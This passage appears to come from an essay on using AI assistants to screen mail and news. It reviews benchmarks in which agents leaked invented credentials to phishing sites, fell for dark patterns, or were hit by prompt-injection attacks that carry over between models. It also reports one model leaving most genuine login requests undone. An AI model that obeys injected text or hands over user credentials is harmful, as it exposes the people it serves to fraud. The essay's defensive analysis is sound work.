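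An assistant can also avoid a scam without helping its user. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models an inbox to sort and access to invented account details. Nobody asked the models to log in anywhere, but all seven sent some details to phishing sites. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1.8% of phishing cases, but it left 88.3% of genuine login requests undone. The researchers count leaving a genuine request undone as a failure, but it may be the right choice for an assistant that was only supposed to sort mail, provided that the assistant tells the user about the request.

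Some of the fake messages concerned a real need, such as a bill that was actually due. The best model found the genuine site and logged in safely in 27.7% of these cases, while Opus 4.8 never did. A filter that drops a fake reminder about a real bill without mentioning the bill stops the fraud, but the reader may still miss the payment.

Studies that directly compare people with AI agents disagree. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested both on dark patterns, which are website designs that trick visitors into unwanted choices, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery. On sites built for the test, the patterns worked on people 31% of the time and on agents between 60% and 79% of the time. *SusBench* (2025) found almost no difference, with people avoiding 67.5% of the patterns and the best agent 68.3%.

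People fell for about a third of the patterns in both studies, so the studies differ mostly in their results for agents. GPT-5 fell for 71% in one and about 32% in the other. Cuvin and colleagues used an AI agent's results to make their artificial patterns harder, which may have put agents at a disadvantage, but agents also did much worse than people on the real websites in that study. The studies also used different software to connect GPT-5 to the browser, which may explain part of the gap. All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier. The results matter more for an assistant that shops than for one that reads.

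Asking the model explicitly to look for deception may help. Markowitz and Hancock found in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* that people were only 50% to 53% accurate at telling truth from lies, and that models were more likely than people to judge what they were given as true. GPT-4 did not flag possible deception unless the researchers asked about it. That model is old, but a newer assistant told only to summarise may still not screen for scams.

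*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared texts by people and language models in six languages. It found that overt AI persuasion could be easier to detect automatically than human persuasion, but subtle AI persuasion was consistently harder.

### When a warning makes the reader less careful

Even an imperfect screener can help if its user stays alert. Let *h* be the chance that someone falls for a hostile message unaided, *m* the share of hostile messages the assistant fails to flag, and *t* the chance that the person falls for an unflagged message. If they heed every warning, their risk with the assistant is *m* × *t*, and the assistant makes them safer as long as

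*m* × *t* < *h*.

Suppose the unaided risk is 15%, which is within the range for simulated phishing. The table shows the risk with an assistant.

| Hostile messages the assistant misses | Reader stays as careful as before (*t* = 15%) | Reader becomes half as careful (*t* = 30%) | Reader believes anything unflagged (*t* = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 50% |
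| 90% | 13.5% | 27% | 90% |

An assistant that misses 5% protects even someone who trusts it completely. One that misses 90%, as four of the agents in the phishing study did, leaves its user worse off once *t* exceeds about 17%. A reader can't tell which row applies from the assistant's success with ordinary spam, because all six agents in the first test caught every old phishing message.

The calculation assumes that the messages the assistant misses are no more convincing than the ones it catches. It also leaves out attacks that work only because the assistant exists, such as hidden instructions that a person would never see. That added risk is small if the assistant only puts a warning beside the original message, larger if it replaces the message with a summary, and larger still if it can take actions.

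False alarms are another drawback, and they affect some readers more than others. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate English emails but 30.6% of those in Bangla. At those rates, it would flag about five of the reader's 200 daily items in English and 61 in Bangla. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but anyone who reads in a less common language should test the assistant in that language first.

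### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker often doesn't know which assistant a person uses, so an attack is more valuable if it works on many models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks often carry over from strong models to weaker ones. When an attack on a task succeeded against GPT-5, it also succeeded against another model 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less resistant model, the figure was 39.1%.

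Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in their public contest. They suggest that attacks on well-trained models exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work only on models with less safety training.

Attacks developed on small open models rarely work on leading ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that text tuned with access to the small models' internal workings succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But text tuned on a small Qwen model worked 24% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. This could be a problem for guardian angels built on an open model, because attackers could download the same model and tune their text on it. Each owner's personal training might change the model enough to stop those attacks, but no one has tested this.

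An attacker can also reuse a model that writes attacks, rather than reusing a fixed text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to attack one leading model, then found that it could also attack others, including GPT-6 Luna, without further training. A standard fixed attack never worked in those tests.

Choosing a more resistant model protects a reader against many attacks designed for weaker ones. But a patient attacker would prefer to practise on the most resistant model, since an attack that works on it will probably work on the others too.

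### One filter for many people

When people use different models, an attack is much less likely to affect most of them at once, but small failures are more common. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working against any given model. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that the attack can reach them all. If people divide equally among ten models that fail independently, there is a 65% chance that it works on at least one model, but only about a 0.16% chance that it works on five or more. The average reader's risk is 10% in both cases.

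This matters most when people need to act together. If a whole town uses one filter and it hides news of the public meeting about the bypass, no one will have a neighbour who saw the news there and can pass it on. A single widely used model also gives attackers more reason to spend months on one attack, because a successful attack would reach more people.

The evidence on transfer shows that real models don't fail independently. Kim and colleagues also found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Ten brands of assistant may therefore provide much less diversity than ten independent models would, especially if several brands use the same underlying model.

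The best argument for a large provider is that it can fix everyone's assistant at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. People who run their own assistants may install a fix months late or never. Gwern's guardian angel would learn from its owner's correction immediately, without waiting for a provider. But that correction would protect only one owner unless the angels shared what they learned, and sharing would give attackers a way to spread false lessons.

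Central repair works only after someone notices the attack. If an attack deceives 10,000 people an hour, a repair after six hours limits the total to 60,000 people. If nobody notices for 30 days, the total reaches 7.2 million. People complain fairly soon about false payments, but they may never complain about suppressed articles.

Some weaknesses also have no simple fix. Tan and colleagues didn't report their phishing results to each model company because they saw no single flaw that a company could patch. The failures came from a combination of the model, its instructions, the software around it and persuasive writing. A provider could improve everyone's protection by training its model on the new emails, but the next variation might still get through.

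### Who should delegate what

The case for such an assistant is strongest for fraud screening, especially for people like the great-aunt who already know that they are easily deceived. They have more to gain than a careful reader and are less able to check messages themselves. The assistant should show its warning beside the full message and should not be able to pay, reply or delete. A relative could still handle doubtful cases, and calls and messages from close family should always get through.

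Sorting newsletters and articles is also reasonable to delegate, because missing one usually does little harm. People who get most of their news from an engagement-driven feed risk less by using an assistant than people who choose their own sources, since the feed already hides most posts from them for the platform's benefit. But they would need an assistant that finds news outside that feed. Someone who receives 20 messages a day has little reason to let an assistant hide any of them.

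Delegation is hardest to justify for payments, legal deadlines and anything else where a single mistake would do serious harm. An assistant can point out such messages, but the person responsible should read the original and confirm any new account number by calling a phone number they already have. This applies particularly to financial controllers and journalists with powerful enemies, because their attackers have a reason to study them and test attacks on the same assistant. They may still want software to warn them about suspicious mail, but they shouldn't assume a message is safe because it didn't trigger a warning.
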